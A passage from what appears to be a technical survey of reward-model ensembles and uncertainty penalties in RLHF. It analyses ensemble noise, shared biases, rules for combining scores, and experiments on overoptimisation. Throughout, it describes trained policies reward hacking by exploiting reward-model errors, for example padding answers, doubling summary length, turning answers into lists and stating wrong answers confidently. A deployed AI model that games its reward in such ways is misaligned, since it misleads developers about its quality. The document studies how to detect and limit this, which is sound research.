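The assumption of equal scatter is easier to check. If it holds and restricted range explains the whole drop, the standard deviation of gold scores among ordinary responses should be about 72% of that among adversarial ones. Restricted range probably contributes to the weak correlation, but the difference between the two sets is too large for it to be the only cause.

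### Noise from small ensembles

Even if true uncertainty were closely related to quality, a small ensemble would estimate that uncertainty poorly. If the scores that K models give a response are independent draws from the same normal distribution, then K−1 times the ratio of estimated to true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with mean K−1 and variance 2(K−1). The standard deviation of the variance estimate is therefore √(2/(K−1)) times the true variance, which is the relative error that Hahami and colleagues state. For two models, it is 141%.

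This noise weakens any correlation with the estimated variance. How much depends on how far the true variance differs between responses. If its standard deviation across responses equals its mean, the correlation shrinks by a factor of 1/√(1 + 4/(K−1)):

| Models | Relative error of the variance | Share of the correlation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 45% |
| 3 | 100% | 58% |
| 5 | 71% | 71% |
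| 10 | 47% | 83% |
| 42 | 22% | 95% |

Noise cannot be the only problem, because Gleave and Irving still found a low correlation between disagreement and error with 42 ensemble members, when very little noise remains.

Shared pretraining probably does not make this noise worse. It makes the models more alike, which reduces the true spread and the sampling error by the same proportion, so the relative error does not change. Label noise likewise affects the formula only if it changes the shape of the score distribution, and none of these studies tested whether it does.

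Noise could still be a cause of the weak result for ordinary responses, even though Bukharin and colleagues used two models for both sets of responses and found a correlation of −0.70 in the adversarial set. The formula treats the two scores as random draws from the same distribution, which is reasonable for ordinary responses. In the adversarial set, training had created a large, systematic gap between the models, so random variation mattered much less.

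Noise and restricted range can also combine to weaken the correlation. Suppose restricted range leaves a correlation of −0.24 between true uncertainty and quality, and the standard deviation of the true score spread across responses is a quarter of its mean. If we then measure uncertainty by the gap between two models' scores, only about 31% of that correlation remains, or −0.07. Together, the two causes could come close to the observed −0.05, although neither would reduce the correlation enough alone.

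Repeating the experiment with more models would help tell these explanations apart. If noise hides a real relationship, the correlation for ordinary responses should move towards −0.24 as the ensemble grows. If the models disagree as much about good ordinary responses as about bad ones, the correlation should stay near zero.

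## What changes when responses leave the training distribution

Reward models can fit the same preference data equally well and still score unfamiliar responses very differently. Suppose we rate answers from 0 to 5 for information and for length, and the two ratings are equal for every answer in the training data. One reward model scores information alone, and another averages information and length. They give every training response the same score, so more data of this kind can't help us choose between them. But a padded answer rated 1 for information and 5 for length gets a 1 from the first model and a 3 from the second.

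The preference data make the reward models agree on familiar responses, but the random seed and pretraining largely determine how each model scores the rest. Researchers call this underspecification. Policy training then moves towards responses on which the models differ, because a policy trained on the averaging model gains reward by padding its responses. Bukharin and colleagues trained their adversarial policy to find such responses, and the correlation between uncertainty and quality on them reached −0.70.

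### Disagreement among 25 reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five pretraining runs. Within each group of 25, the models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But equally accurate models can still disagree. The largest models ranked 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries correctly on average, so two of them could in principle make mistakes on entirely different pairs and disagree on about 57% of all pairs.

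Eisenstein and colleagues then drew several summaries of each post, kept the one that a given reward model scored highest, and scored it with the other models too. These are the average scores for the largest models:

| Summaries drawn | Selecting model | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
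| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The gap between the selecting model and models from other pretraining runs grew from 0.27 with four summaries to 0.53 with 64. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute such gaps to distribution shift, but selection alone could produce them. When two models' scores for ordinary summaries are imperfectly correlated, part of any top score is an error that the other model doesn't share. If the relationship between their scores is linear, the other model's gain will be the same fraction of the selecting model's gain however many summaries we draw. In the table that fraction is 76% each time. These figures show that the models already disagreed about ordinary summaries, but not that they disagreed more about rare ones.

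Better evidence comes from RLHF, which moves the policy much further. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each post and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell during training, most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for models from different pretraining runs. Prompt-specific offsets can't explain the fall, because the models ranked summaries of the same post. Part of the fall might occur because RLHF often makes a policy's samples more alike. Reward models will agree less about the order of five nearly identical summaries, even if their scores for each one are no further apart.

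### Better responses can be unfamiliar too

Unfamiliar responses are not always worse, and a policy cannot improve without moving away from the reference policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove this for the usual objective with a KL penalty. When a policy maximises that objective, its average reward exceeds the reference policy's by exactly

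$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

The gain in average reward is zero only if the policy hasn't changed. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers to a prompt equally often, a concise one with quality 1 and a padded one with quality 0. With β at 0.5 and a perfect reward model, the optimal policy gives the concise answer 88% of the time, so average quality rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The KL divergences between the two policies, one in each direction, are 0.33 and 0.43, and β times their sum is the gain of 0.38.

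This policy has moved away from the reference policy only by giving one familiar answer more often. Much of the early improvement in training can come from this kind of change. Once the best familiar answers dominate, further improvement requires answers that the reference policy rarely or never gives. Some of these will be better than anything in the preference data, and others will exploit errors in the reward model. Reward models may disagree about both kinds.

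Scores can also stay fairly accurate as a policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward. The paper calibrates the judge on answers from four other models, freezes it, and uses it to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Over the 25,600 answers the policy produced in a training run, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a standard judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, these questions had an answer key, and the result may not carry over to open-ended prompts or to much longer training.

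### Whether the estimate rises at all

An uncertainty estimate can flag unfamiliar responses only if it rises for them. Sun and colleagues tested this on ordinary chat from RewardBench and five specialised datasets (two of mathematics and one each of legal questions, Chinese text and Japanese text). They compared PURM, which predicts a distribution of rewards, with an ensemble of five reward models and a single model with several reward heads. The ensemble and the multi-head model each gave nearly the same average uncertainty on all six datasets. PURM's uncertainty was higher on the specialised datasets than on chat.

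Offsets could explain part of the flat result for the ensemble. If Sun and colleagues trained the five models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, as their description suggests, arbitrary offsets add to the spread on every dataset and can hide a real difference. The pretraining data for the underlying language model, Llama 3.1, presumably also included mathematics and Chinese, so these subjects may have been more familiar than they seem.

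The rise in PURM's uncertainty is also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues measured uncertainty on each dataset as the average overlap between the reward distributions of its responses. This overlap grows as the mean scores get closer together, so a dataset of uniformly good mathematical solutions would look uncertain even if PURM predicted the same spread as for chat. The test also doesn't show whether the more uncertain responses were worse or had less accurate scores.

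World models with frozen features are a clearer example of an uncertainty estimate that barely rises on unusual inputs. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, unusual actions raised the prediction error after ten steps to 2.6 times its level for ordinary actions, but raised disagreement to only 1.2 times. By step 50, disagreement was lower for the unusual actions than for the ordinary ones. Reward heads on a frozen language model could fail in the same way.

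The Laplace method of Yang and colleagues should be more sensitive, because it covers weights throughout the network. They tested it with a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, drawing 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Choosing the best of 12,500 gives a KL divergence of about 8.4 from the original policy. As the number of responses to choose from grew, the uncertainty penalty became larger, and the gold score of responses chosen without it eventually fell. Penalising uncertainty improved the gold score, and an ensemble with the Laplace penalty did better than the ensemble alone.

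The growth of the penalty is weak evidence. In a linear head, doubling a response's features doubles both its score and its uncertainty, so high scores can come with high uncertainty whether or not they are wrong. The improvement in gold score is stronger evidence, because a penalty that rose in proportion to the score would leave the ranking unchanged. This penalty must have lowered some overrated responses relative to better ones.

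All 12,500 responses came from the SFT policy, which had also produced the reward model's training responses. Uncertainty therefore helped even though the candidates were in-distribution in the usual sense. Uncertainty may have almost no correlation with quality across ordinary responses and still improve best-of-n sampling with a large n, because the result depends on choosing among the few responses with the highest scores, many of which are inflated.

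### Failures that a whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five ways in which trained policies differed sharply from both the reference policy and the preference data. An ensemble did not prevent these changes, even when its members came from different pretraining runs. On the helpful-dialogue task, about half of the answers became lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

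Some of these habits exaggerate a weak pattern in the data. The Reddit summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected and copied slightly more from the original posts. Shorter news summaries have fewer chances to be wrong, so any reward model for factual accuracy can learn to favour them. The lists are harder to explain, because about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists.

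Some members behaved differently from others. Policies trained on three of the five members individually produced lists about half the time, as did the policy trained on the whole ensemble. The ensemble policy's reward was the mean score, with no penalty for disagreement, so these results don't show how much a penalty would have helped.

A penalty for disagreement can be too small even when disagreement grows as expected. Suppose five reward models add 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every 100 worthless extra words. An answer that is 50 words too long is overrated by 0.5 on average, and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.035. At 500 words too long, both figures are ten times larger, at 5 and 0.35. Subtracting one standard deviation therefore removes only 7% of the inflation in both cases. Removing all of it would take a penalty about 14 times as strong, which would also apply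 to harmless disagreements.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this shared extrapolation explains their results. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close comparisons but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may continue the same trend. The researchers expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness because it doesn't account for distance from the training data.

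More data from the original policy may not correct the trend. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that a reward model fitted to the initial policy's responses is an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind may not produce the right parameters. For example, if the initial policy writes only short answers, and the longer ones among them are better, training on more of these answers can make every ensemble member more confident that longer is always better.

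The paper addresses this by retraining the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can only emphasise responses already in the data, so it gives the reward model no information about a completely new kind of answer.

### What a larger ensemble converges to

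Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove what happens when reward models share a bias and the ensemble grows. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from one training procedure, with bounded scores, and write r̄ for the average score that the procedure would give over infinitely many draws. A policy trained on the mean of n reward models has an expected true reward that approaches that of a policy trained on r̄:

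$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(R_n)}[r^*] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\bar r)}[r^*] \quad\text{at a rate of } 1/\sqrt{n}$$

R_n is the ensemble's mean score and r* is the true reward. The ensemble approaches the ideal policy if r̄ equals r*, and otherwise approaches a policy trained on the bias its members share.

In the example with two answers, suppose the procedure overrates the padded answer by 2 on average. Then r̄ is 1 for the concise answer and 2 for the padded one, and the optimal policy gives the padded answer 88% of the time. As the ensemble grows, average quality approaches 0.12, below the untrained reference policy's 0.50. Adding members removes only the errors that differ between them, and they all share this average overrating.

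The proof also helps explain why agreement on ordinary responses guarantees so little. It bounds the difference in true reward between two policies by a constant times the typical difference between their reward models' scores on the reference policy's responses. That constant can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With M at 2, this is about 6,000 for β = 0.5 and more than 10¹⁸ for β = 0.1. Real policies may differ far less than the bound allows, but when the KL penalty is weak (small β), the bound doesn't rule out very large effects from small score differences on ordinary responses.

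Changing the training procedure changes r̄, so mixing models from different families may reduce the bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the one based on Llama to variants of "Freedom". The researchers found the same kind of difference when they trained reward models on different base models with identical data and settings. The models in a Llama ensemble might therefore all score "Freedom" highest largely because of their common pretraining.

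Mixing reward models helps only if their biases differ. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, so an ensemble containing both types would disagree about length. But all five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. A policy trained on these models could therefore become overconfident without causing much disagreement among them.

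Adding known failures to the training data may not solve the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on examples of exploits that a policy had found. The retrained model's average accuracy on the test set was similar to the original's. When a policy was trained on the new model, its scores on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell, and most of its exploits were different from the earlier ones.

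Developers can test whether an uncertainty estimate reacts to unfamiliar responses by using foreign-language answers or garbled text. This is easier than finding out whether reward models share an error, because developers do not need to know how good each response is. An ensemble can react to unfamiliar responses and still miss serious failures. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the summaries during training, yet the policy trained on an ensemble of them still learned to write summaries twice as long.

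## What an uncertainty penalty does to policy training

Training a policy on several reward models requires combining their scores for each response into one reward. An uncertainty penalty lowers that reward when the scores disagree. This can stop the policy from exploiting an error that only some of the models make, but it also changes the ranking of ordinary responses, for which disagreement is almost useless as a measure of quality. Some experiments have found large gains from a penalty and others none. Much of the difference comes from the choice of baseline and how strongly the policy was optimised.

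### Rules for combining scores

Suppose K reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, with mean r̄ and standard deviation u. Four rules are common:

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ |
| Minimum | lowest of r₁, …, r_K |
| Mean minus variance | r̄ − λu² |
| Mean minus standard deviation | r̄ − λu |

Coste and colleagues tested the first three on language models. The mean gives limited protection. If one of five models overrates a response by 5 points, the mean still rises by 1, so the policy can increase its reward by exploiting a single faulty model. With the minimum, overrating raises the reward only if every model does it, but one model can block a good response by underrating it.

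Zhai et al. and Bukharin et al. subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. Bukharin et al. treat this as the same method as Coste's, but the two penalties need different values of λ. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance, so the strength of a variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards.

Taking the minimum score works much like the standard-deviation rule. The lowest of five normally distributed scores averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten averages 1.54 below. Adding models therefore increases the penalty, even if the models disagree no more than before.

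### One formula behind three of the rules

Hahami and colleagues showed in June 2026 that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all follow from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p can simply give each of the K scores equal probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays a price for moving away from p:

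$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \,\big\}$$

To find the minimum, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence between Q and Q* gives, for any Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

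Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q equals Q*. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the formula reduces to the mean. When β is very small, the lowest score dominates the average, so for K scores the result is about min(r) + β log K, which approaches the minimum as β goes to zero.

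If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), so

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation that ignores skewness and higher-order terms. The standard-deviation rule comes from a slightly different adversary, one limited to a KL divergence of at most ε. Shifting a Gaussian down by δ gives a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²), so this adversary can lower the mean by up to σ√(2ε). A λ of 1 corresponds to ε = 0.5.

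Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty. This leaves developers with one fewer setting to tune, but they acknowledge that the two need not be equal. The choice can greatly change λ. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, but they set λ to 0.1 in the training runs where they tracked disagreement.

The same paper derives a reward that rises with uncertainty. If the policy is treated as the result of Bayesian inference, with no adversary, the effective reward becomes β log E[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) for a Gaussian. So uncertainty alone does not justify a penalty. A developer should use the mean score if they care only about average quality and the mean scores are right on average for both uncertain and certain responses. The argument for a penalty is that optimisation selects responses whose mean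 scores are too high, and uncertainty helps identify them.

### Two responses under each rule

Suppose five reward models score response A at 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and response B at 0.5, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3. A has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 0.025. B has a higher mean, 1.4, but a variance of 0.485. The table compares the variance penalty with the exact formula, applied to the five scores with β = 1/(2λ):

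| λ | β | A, variance penalty | B, variance penalty | A, exact | B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | −1.03 | 1.02 | 0.66 |

B scores higher at λ = 0.5 and A scores higher at λ = 1. The ranking switches at λ = 0.65, where B's extra penalty cancels its 0.3 lead in mean score. A also ranks higher by minimum score (0.9 to 0.5) and by mean minus one standard deviation (0.94 to 0.70). The scores don't show which choice is correct. If B's real quality is 1.4, a penalty strong enough to reject it makes the policy worse.

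At λ = 5, B's reward is −1.03, far below the lowest score any model gave it. A Gaussian with B's variance has a long lower tail, and a strong penalty amounts to assuming that B's quality might lie there. The exact formula can't give a reward below the lowest score, because the adversary can only reweight the five scores.

This difference would have a large effect on training. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often and the policy's β is 0.1. The optimal policy chooses B 95% of the time with the mean as its reward, about 3% of the time with the exact formula, and about twice in a billion choices with the variance penalty.

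The variance penalty also ignores whether an outlying score is high or low. Suppose four models score one response 1 and the fifth scores it 3, while four models score another response 1.8 and the fifth scores it −0.2. Both responses have a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.8, so with λ = 1 both get a reward of 0.6. The exact formula with β = 0.5 gives the first 1.11 and the second 0.57, because it gives low scores more weight. Estimating this asymmetry takes more than a handful of models, though, and Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles.

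### The cost of an uninformative penalty

Bukharin and colleagues warned that penalising uncertainty directly might add noise to training. A short calculation shows how much. Let μ be the mean score, u the uncertainty and q the response's quality, and suppose that u has no correlation with either μ or q. Subtracting λu then leaves the reward's covariance with quality unchanged and adds λ²Var(u) to its variance, so

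$$\mathrm{corr}(\mu-\lambda u,\;q) = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\mu,q)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)/\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}}$$

If the mean score has a correlation of 0.6 with quality, and all the quantities are normally distributed, the results are:

| Spread of the penalty, relative to the mean score | Correlation with quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.60 | 70% |
| 1/4 | 0.58 | 70% |
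| 1/2 | 0.54 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 59% |

A weak penalty only slightly reduces the quality gain from best-of-n sampling. If the penalty's spread is half that of the mean score, the gain falls by about 11%, whatever the value of n. The loss rises to 29% if the penalty varies as much as the score. For policy training, the relevant spread is among responses to the same prompt.

Arbitrary offsets between reward models can do more damage than this. In the earlier example, where five models scored two responses, adding 3 to both of the fifth model's scores left its preference unchanged. With λ = 1, the variance-penalized scores for the first and second responses are 1.98 and 0.98 before the shift, but 0.48 and 0.68 after it, so the offset reverses the ranking. The mean rises by 0.6 for both responses and keeps them in the right order.

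In the same calculation, a penalty can help or hurt even when the correlation between uncertainty and quality is near zero. Suppose u is unrelated to quality but has a correlation of 0.3 with the mean score. Part of a high score is then associated with uncertainty and not with quality, and a small penalty removes it. The best penalty has 0.3 times the spread of the mean score and raises the correlation with quality from 0.60 to 0.63. If the correlation between u and the mean score is −0.3 instead, the same penalty lowers the correlation with quality to 0.53. The correlation of −0.05 that Bukharin and colleagues found therefore makes a large benefit on ordinary responses unlikely, but the effect also depends on how uncertainty varies with the mean score, which they did not report.

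### Experiments in which penalties helped

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In the main experiments, each reward model had 44 million parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. They ran every experiment twice, once with clean labels and once with 25% of them reversed to imitate disagreement between annotators.

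In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of five reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result of using each model alone. With clean labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all achieved this gain. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the mean was used, but not when the minimum or the variance penalty was used.

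They also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. A policy still gains from an exploit that raises the mean score by more than it raises the penalty. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped overoptimisation without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. With noisy labels, the mean did best with a KL weight of 0.1, ten times the weight that the penalised rules needed.

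Zhai and colleagues applied an uncertainty penalty using their LoRA ensembles. They subtract the standard deviation after centring it on the average of all the responses seen so far, so a response with below-average uncertainty gets a small bonus. They argue for the penalty on the grounds that the KL term can reward bad responses. If a bad response has become half as likely but is still sampled during training, the logarithm in that term is −0.69, and with β = 0.1 the response earns a bonus of 0.07. An uncertainty penalty avoids this problem if the estimated uncertainty is high for such responses.

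In a summarisation experiment with four seeds, a policy trained on the mean of the LoRA ensemble overoptimised, but one trained with the penalty did not. As intended, the penalised policy ended with a lower score from the reward models and a higher gold score. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may be too conservative for good responses slightly outside the usual range.

The comparison with standard RLHF is harder to interpret. Standard RLHF used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, which ranked 68.5% of test pairs correctly on the question-answering task. The LoRA ensemble ranked 72.0% correctly, so the penalised policy also had a better reward to learn from.

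In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that penalising responses one at a time is too pessimistic. Their uncertainty estimate, b√(e⊤M⁻¹e), needs only one reward model and has the same form as the Bayesian linear head's formula. Here e is the response's feature vector, M summarises the features of the training responses, and b sets the size of the region in which the true head weights probably lie.

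A penalty on each response uses the weights in that region that are worst for that response, so the penalties on different responses can use incompatible weights. AdvPO, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses the single set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. If ē is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, the total penalty is b√(ē⊤M⁻¹ē), which is never larger than the average of the separate penalties.

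Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, with features (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each has an uncertainty of 0.5. Penalising each response separately gives an average penalty of 0.5. But an error in the second weight changes the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, so it cancels out in the policy's average score. The average feature vector is zero, so AdvPO applies no penalty.

AdvPO also subtracts the features of reference responses, such as good answers written by people, to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks, dialogue from Anthropic's HH dataset and TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 and human annotators then compared the policies' responses. The margins below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

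| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against plain PPO | +6.5 | +20 |
| AdvPO against per-response penalty | +11.5 | +37 |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | +11 | +57 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | +10.5 | +16 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | +6 | +57 |

Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries comes from the reference responses. Its margin over PPO falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO uses them too. AdvPO also beat a version of itself without reference responses by 57 points, the same as its margin over plain PPO, so pessimism alone may have added very little on this task.

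Both policies in the first row used a single reward model, so the penalty's modest effect there cannot come from averaging. The rounding of the percentages suggests 200 comparisons for dialogue and 100 for summaries. If so, the policy trained with the penalty won 67 dialogue comparisons and lost 54, and won 50 summary comparisons and lost 30. Chance could easily explain the dialogue result but probably not the summary result.

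### Making uncertain responses harder to change

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* multiplies the KL term for each response by the variance of its reward, instead of lowering the reward. Changing the probability of a response with an uncertain reward is then penalized more heavily, so training tends to leave that probability near its original value.

For each of seven combinations of policy and reward model, the paper compares 80 policies trained with ordinary PPO to 80 trained with the variance-weighted version. Average true reward did not differ significantly between the two methods in any combination. The variance-weighted policies varied less, and fewer of them ended up worse than the reference policy. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the share that ended up worse was 29% with ordinary PPO and 5% with the variance-weighted version. In the other combinations,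 the reduction ranged from 5 to 29 percentage points.

Those other six combinations are a very favourable test because the variance described the reward error perfectly. A language model gave each response an interval of possible scores, training used a random score from that interval, and the evaluation treated the midpoint as the true score. The weighting can also make the KL term much stronger overall. An interval from 60 to 70 has a variance of 8.3, which makes the term more than eight times as strong as in ordinary PPO. The stronger term alone could explain some of the narrower spread.

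A later paper by the same researchers supports the approach with a theorem. Banerjee and colleagues assume that reward errors are Gaussian with mean zero and that policy updates are small. They prove that, among the distance measures they consider, weighting by the covariance of the errors gives the lowest probability of making the policy worse. This probability depends only on the direction of the update, so taking smaller steps would not reduce it. Assuming zero-mean errors excludes any error that every training run would reproduce.

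### Experiments without a clear advantage

Bukharin and colleagues compared their adversarial training method with a penalised ensemble, whose reward was the mean minus λ times the standard deviation, with λ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0. They also tested an ensemble that used the mean alone. They plot the results for the trained policies but do not tabulate them, and they report no clear advantage of the penalty over the mean. Their own method matched or beat every baseline, but its improvement at the best point in training was small. It helped mostly by preventing the policy from deteriorating later.

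A more direct comparison appeared in August 2026. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested six ways of combining five reward models on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. For each of 120 test problems, a small language model produced 32 answers and each rule picked one:

| Rule | Correct answers selected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% | 3.3–12.5% |
| CARE, a method that models shared errors | 9.2% | 4.2–14.2% |
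| Mean | 10.0% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Minimum | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |
| Uncertainty penalty | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |
| Weights based on error covariance | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |

The gap between the penalty and the mean is one problem out of 120. The interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so a small loss and a useful gain both remain possible. The task was also unusually hard for the model that wrote the answers. Only 3% of its answers were correct, though a perfect selector would have found a correct one for about 37% of the problems. All the rules fell far short of that, which suggests that the reward models often ranked the same wrong answers above correct ones.

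*Pessimism's Paradox*, from June 2026, raises the possibility that caution can increase reward hacking. It trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model by DPO, with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. It then trained each version with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, using the mean score of three smaller reward models as the reward. The paper measures reward hacking as the area in which the normalised reward score exceeds normalised accuracy. This area was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the most conservative version had the most hacking.

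This is weak evidence against uncertainty penalties, because the study did not use one. Instead, it kept the policy close to the reference policy during an earlier stage of training. The result is also fragile. It rests on three values being in increasing order, which would happen by chance one time in six. The gap between reward score and accuracy was negative for most of training, which is the opposite of hacking, and the measure discards negative values. The later training also used a stronger KL term for the versions with a higher β, so the earlier stage was not the only difference between them. The measured entropy was almost identical in all three versions, which conflicts with the paper's explanation that a high β reduces the variety of the policy's responses. The proof in the paper's appendix also derives the opposite relationship.

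### Separating the penalty from averaging

A penalised ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, which cancels some of the errors they don't share, and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between them. Comparing it with a single reward model measures both effects together.

In Coste's best-of-n experiment with clean labels, averaging can account for the whole improvement of about 30%, since the plain mean did as well as the other rules. The GSM8K test also suggests that averaging helps more than the penalty. Averaged over all possible panels, the mean of five reward models selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model, with an interval of 0.3 to 5.8. Adding the penalty raised this by another 0.8 points, with an interval that includes zero. The penalty also didn't reduce how much the scores overstated the quality of the selected answer relative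 to the other answers. In Afrin and Shihab's measurements of this overstatement, only covariance weighting did no worse than the mean.

The best evidence for the penalty itself comes from three comparisons that hold averaging fixed: Coste's experiments with noisy labels, Zhai's summarisation experiment, and the single-model comparison by Zhang and colleagues. In the first two, the gold score fell late in optimisation when the policy was trained on the mean alone, but not when the penalty was added.

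Label noise may have made the penalty more useful in Coste's experiments. Each reward model trained for five epochs on data with a quarter of the labels wrong, and different random seeds may have led the models to learn different mistakes from those labels. The models disagreed much more from the start than models trained on clean labels. Mistakes that differ between models show up as disagreement, so a penalty can act on them. Real preference data are noisy too, but models can also all learn the same bias from them.

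### Early and late in training

Early in training, the policy produces responses similar to those the reward models were trained on. Uncertainty is a poor guide to which of these are better, so penalizing it makes the reward slightly less accurate. Later, the policy may find responses that some reward models overrate, and the penalty starts to correct their inflated scores. With a fixed λ, the same penalty weight has to work in both periods.

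The experiments fit this pattern. Choosing the best of 32 answers, as in the GSM8K test, gives a KL divergence of only about 2.5 from the original policy, so a penalty has few exploits to prevent. Coste and colleagues chose from up to 12,500 responses, a KL divergence of about 8.4, and the mean's problem with noisy labels appeared only under strong selection.

The penalty's effect also depends on how quickly uncertainty rises during training. Zhai and colleagues found that an ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty rose steeply while the policy was still improving, and then differed little between good responses and overoptimised ones. Penalising that uncertainty would have discouraged useful changes. After they added the training term that makes the members' weights differ, uncertainty rose more gradually and kept rising as the policy overoptimised.

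An uncertainty penalty may help little if a developer can measure true quality throughout training, because they can keep the best checkpoint. Developers who have only the reward models can't see when quality starts to fall, so protection against a late decline helps them more than a comparison of best checkpoints suggests. They have other options, including a stronger KL penalty, but in Coste's experiments relying on that alone produced a worse policy.

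A penalty that works also removes some of the evidence that it is useful. When Coste and colleagues trained on noisy labels with the plain mean, the variance between the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%, because the penalised policy produced few responses on which the models disagreed strongly. Measuring the correlation between uncertainty and quality on that policy's responses might therefore show almost none, since the penalty had discouraged the responses that would have revealed it.

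## Uses that rely only on high uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty changes the reward of every response, including ordinary ones whose uncertainty is almost unrelated to their quality. Other methods act only on the most uncertain responses. Developers can turn these into training examples, send them to a better judge or discard them. These methods still need high uncertainty to be informative, but they don't need uncertainty to show which of two ordinary answers is better.

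### Training on responses that fool the reward model

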